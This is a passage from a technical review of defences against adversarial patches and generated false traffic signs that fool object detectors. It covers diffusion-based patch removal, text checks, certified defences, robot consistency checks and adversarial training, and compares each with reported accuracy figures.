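where $I$ is the original image, $\tilde{I}$ the redrawn one, and $A$ is 1 for pixels that changed a lot and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Because the program replaces suspicious areas with plausible content, a false alarm does less damage than it would with a patch finder that paints the area black.

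DisPatch raised average precision from 68.6% to 89.3% against three kinds of person-hiding attack on three detectors. On clean photographs, average precision rose slightly, from 93.9% to 95.1%, perhaps because the diffusion model was trained on the same dataset as the detectors.

The team also printed a pixel-optimised patch and filmed a person wearing it. The patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames without the defence, depending on the light, and in 17% to 26% with it. The team counted the person as hidden whenever the detector's confidence was 0.9 or less, which makes the attack look stronger than it would at the usual threshold of 0.5. For appearing attacks, the team used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. The defence reduced the share of photographs in which a detector reported any false object on the patch from 42.4% to 24.8%.

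DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 4 m in that time, and its developers recommend DisPatch for recorded video rather than driving.

The DisPatch tests included natural-looking patches made by a GAN but none from a text-to-image model. On YOLOv3, DisPatch raised average precision from 49.8% to 90.3% for a garish patch and from 70.7% to 84.0% for the GAN patch. Text-to-image patches may be even harder to defend against. DisPatch assumes that a diffusion model will change a patch a lot because the patch is unlike the model's training images, but the model may change very little in an image that a diffusion model generated. Half of the patch also remains visible each time the model fills in the gaps, so the model could restore a patch such as a red octagon.

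Ma, Aldeen and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises against it as well. They trained patches to survive DisPatch's redrawing, but this made the patches much weaker, and DisPatch still restored average precision to about 90% for the garish ones. Fooling the detector and surviving the redrawing required conflicting changes to the pixels. Optimising through a diffusion model might reduce that conflict, but the team didn't try it.

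### Reading the sign

Sato and colleagues suggest a simpler check, in which software reads the lettering and rejects any supposed stop sign that lacks the word "stop". On DeepFloyd IF's images, the check caught 92% of signs with altered text, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. It caught as few as 40% when the prompts altered one of the other cues. This may be because those signs kept their lettering, since a blue sign that says STOP passes the check.

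A false-alarm rate of 4% would be a problem on the road, where genuine signs vastly outnumber adversarial ones. If a car passed 1,000 genuine stop signs for each false one, the check would reject about 40 genuine signs for every false one it caught. Ignoring a real stop sign is usually more dangerous than obeying a false one. The generated test images were also large and clean. On the road, letters 25 cm high would be about 17 pixels tall at 30 m with the camera assumed earlier, and a tree or dirt might hide some of them.

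Speed-limit signs are better suited to this defence because their purpose is to show a number. DiffSign's false 5 km/h signs have something else in place of the number, so a car that accepted a speed limit only after separately reading a number might ignore most of them. Ma and colleagues recommend that detectors rely more on text, but they report no test of this, and an attacker could try to fool the reading software too.

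The DiffSign paper tested ContraNet, a consistency check. ContraNet compares what an image seems to show with the features that led the model to its answer, and treats a mismatch as a sign of attack. In the paper's examples, it caught the DiffSign images without text and missed those with text. The paper gives no detection rates, so these examples don't establish how well the check works.

### What it costs to evade a check

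An attacker who controls the style of an image can choose which cues to keep. A smooth, natural picture evades a check for noisy texture, and adding lettering can defeat a check that depends on text. But in Ma and colleagues' tests, lettering weakened the disguise while strengthening the attack, and imitating a reference image made false stop signs less successful.

A check based on recognition cues can therefore be useful even if attackers can pass it. If the only images that pass also look like stop signs to people, the attacker gains little over putting up a counterfeit sign, which someone would be likely to report. But that trade-off isn't guaranteed. Ma and colleagues note that people may not be able to read the text in some images that got past ContraNet, so those images may have stayed disguised.

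Requiring several cues at once would make attacks harder, but it would also cause more false alarms. Four independent checks that each reject 4% of genuine signs would together reject 15%.

### Certified defences

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against every patch within stated limits. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) gives a definition for image classifiers. Take a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y_0$, a classifier $f$ and a function $w$ that can raise a warning. The defence certifies $x$ if, for every version $x'$ that an attacker could make with an allowed patch,

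$$f(x') = y_0 \quad \text{or} \quad w(x') = \text{True}$$

If an image is certified, a patch on it can't cause a wrong label without triggering a warning. The method can't certify every image, so researchers compare defences by the share of clean images they certify.

A certified defence's guarantee depends on the size and number of patches, not on how natural they look. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, assumes a single patch that hides an object. Zheng and colleagues tested it on YOLOv3 with one T-SEA patch per image and measured an average precision of 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet, which has no guarantee. When Ma, Aldeen and colleagues used photographs in which every person had a patch, ObjectSeeker lowered the average for Faster R-CNN and DETR from 70% with no defence to 50%.

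A false stop sign poses a more basic problem. Suppose a defence guaranteed that no sign-sized patch could make a detector report a stop sign. That would include a patch showing a perfect stop sign, so the detector could never report a real one of that size either. To have both the guarantee and normal detection, the car would need information beyond the camera image about whether a sign belongs there.

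### Agreement with another source

Robots already measure the positions of their own joints, and a printed patch cannot change those measurements, though it can change what the camera records. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that estimates the robot's position from the camera image and compares it with the measured position. Under attack, the estimate from the image is badly wrong.

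The researchers tested this defence on a real arm that had to pick up a toy duck and put it in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials and completed the task in 16. The check doesn't depend on how the patch looks, so it should in principle also work against generated pictures that disturb the robot's estimate of its position, but a picture that changed only the robot's plan might go undetected.

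A car could compare a detected sign with a map, or require detections in many consecutive frames. Ma and colleagues tested neither as a defence. Requiring agreement across frames might filter out images that work only at certain distances, as Sato and colleagues' prints seem to. It would do little against DiffSign's stop sign, which Faster R-CNN detected in every frame of the sunny-day test. A map could expose even a convincing false sign, but a car that always gave the map priority would ignore new and temporary signs.

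### Training the detector to resist

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the detector's training:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each training image $x$ with correct answer $y$, the software looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the detector's error $L$. It then adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error.

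*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines strong patches on some objects with faint noise over the whole image. It splits each patch into small squares and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people under adaptive attacks. AdvPatch is a square patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothes of a computer-generated person.

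| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The patch finders gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing once the attacker took them into account. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports a similar failure in the physical world. PBCAT lowered detection performance on clean photographs by 0.8 percentage points, a small loss compared with the gain. In the computer-generated scenes without an attack, it raised average precision from 86.4% to 92.5%.

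Training on patches alone left average precision under AdvPatch at 35.4%, slightly lower than with no defence. Adding the faint noise raised it to 72.8%. The benefit varied by detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

Li, Zhu and colleagues report that natural patches made by a GAN for other detectors lost nearly all their effect on the trained detector. They didn't test patches from a diffusion model. Their physical evidence was four videos of clothing from earlier studies, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. They argue that digital tests are enough because attacks weaken in print, but Ji and colleagues' patches with the learned word worked better in print than on screen.

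Training against one generation of patches may not protect against the next. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly trained YOLOv10 on patches, then made new patches against the trained detector. Later versions of the detector resisted patches better than earlier ones, but newer patches still kept detection performance from fully recovering.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) adds a defence that separates an image into spectral components. Against AdvPatch, an ordinary pixel attack, it raised the average precision of RF-DETR, a recent detector, from 72.7% to 89.2%. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues use a vision-language model to guide the training of a sign classifier,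 without using any adversarial images. They test the classifier against shadows, light and printed stickers rather than generated signs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Developers can use the same prompts as attackers to learn what a detector relies on. Photographs of blue stop signs are rare, but a developer can generate as many images of them as needed. If detection drops sharply when one cue changes, the detector probably depends on that cue.

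The table shows how often YOLOv5 detected a stop sign in Sato and colleagues' images from each generator.

| Cue altered | DeepFloyd IF | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 76% | 50% |
| Shape | 52% | 36% | 24% |
| Colour | 58% | 48% | 40% |
| Text | 78% | 32% | 56% |
| Pattern | 64% | 10% | 48% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 6% |

A developer who used only DeepFloyd IF would conclude that YOLOv5 relies mainly on shape and colour. With DALL-E 2, pattern and text would seem more important. With Stable Diffusion 2, changing the text raised the detection rate slightly. A test with one generator therefore partly measures how that generator follows the prompt.

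Comparing detectors on the same pictures is safer. Changing the colour of DeepFloyd IF's signs lowered YOLOv5's detection rate by 30 percentage points, but YOLOv3 still detected every sign. YOLOv3 evidently depends much less on colour, at least in these images.

DiffSign's images are less suitable for this kind of test because the optimiser can compensate for a missing cue by strengthening something else. That may be why the detector still recognised a stop sign 54% of the time with all four cues removed. Ma and colleagues write that removing shape or colour increases the success rate, but their figures show the reverse, as removing either one gave the lowest success rates of any single-cue removal. The figures are still consistent with their conclusion that the detector relies on shape and colour.

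Comparing a detector with people helps developers decide what to fix. On DiffSign's signs, the two differed most when the text was missing, so a developer who wanted the detector to agree with people would start with that case.

### Generated patches as training data

Defenders can also train on the kind of image that exposed a weakness in testing. Most results so far are for patch finders. Zheng and colleagues built a collection of 94,000 images with 94 patches, including diffusion-made ones, and retrained three patch finders on part of it. The table gives the average precision for detecting people before and after retraining.

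| Patch finder | Diffusion-made patches | AdvCloak (not in training) | AdvTshirt (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 68.5% → 76.5% | 4.2% → 71.3% | 34.3% → 64.5% |
| Adyolo | 69.3% → 76.8% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 8.2% → 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | 71.4% → 85.7% | 52.2% → 73.2% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

The average gain across all seven kinds of patch tested was 15.1 percentage points, or 12.5 without SAC's very large improvement on AdvCloak. For diffusion-made patches, the average gain was 10 points.

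Lin, Chu and colleagues had less success with an earlier version of this idea. They pasted 1,000 of their own diffusion-made patches into 10,000 photographs and retrained SAC on the results, but this weakened their attack only slightly. In the later test, SAC also gained less than NAPGuard on diffusion-made patches, so the choice of patch finder matters as well as the data.

The gains on AdvCloak and AdvTshirt show that varied training data can help against unfamiliar patches, but neither comes from a text-to-image model. Zheng and colleagues split their collection by image, so the same diffusion-made patches may appear in both training and testing. So we still don't know whether a retrained patch finder would recognise pictures from a new generator or in a new style. The main paper gives no results for the retrained patch finders on clean images, so it is unclear how much, if at all, retraining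 reduces their accuracy there.

Photographs of printed patches would include the folds, lighting and camera errors that digitally pasted patches lack. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) notes that public collections of patches are limited and that several teams have had to build their own. Wang, Ma and Jiang offer their T-shirt photographs for developing and testing patch finders, though they report no defence results on them. The collection has only nine designs, so it is probably better suited to testing than to training.

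Developers could train a traffic-sign detector on Sato and colleagues' public images, but they would first have to decide how to label them. If they label every sign with an unusual colour "not a stop sign", the detector may learn to ignore real signs that have faded to pink. Adding photographs of faded, dirty and partly hidden signs, labelled as genuine, might prevent this. Developers could then test the detector on a separate set of such photographs to see whether the training had made it miss more real signs.
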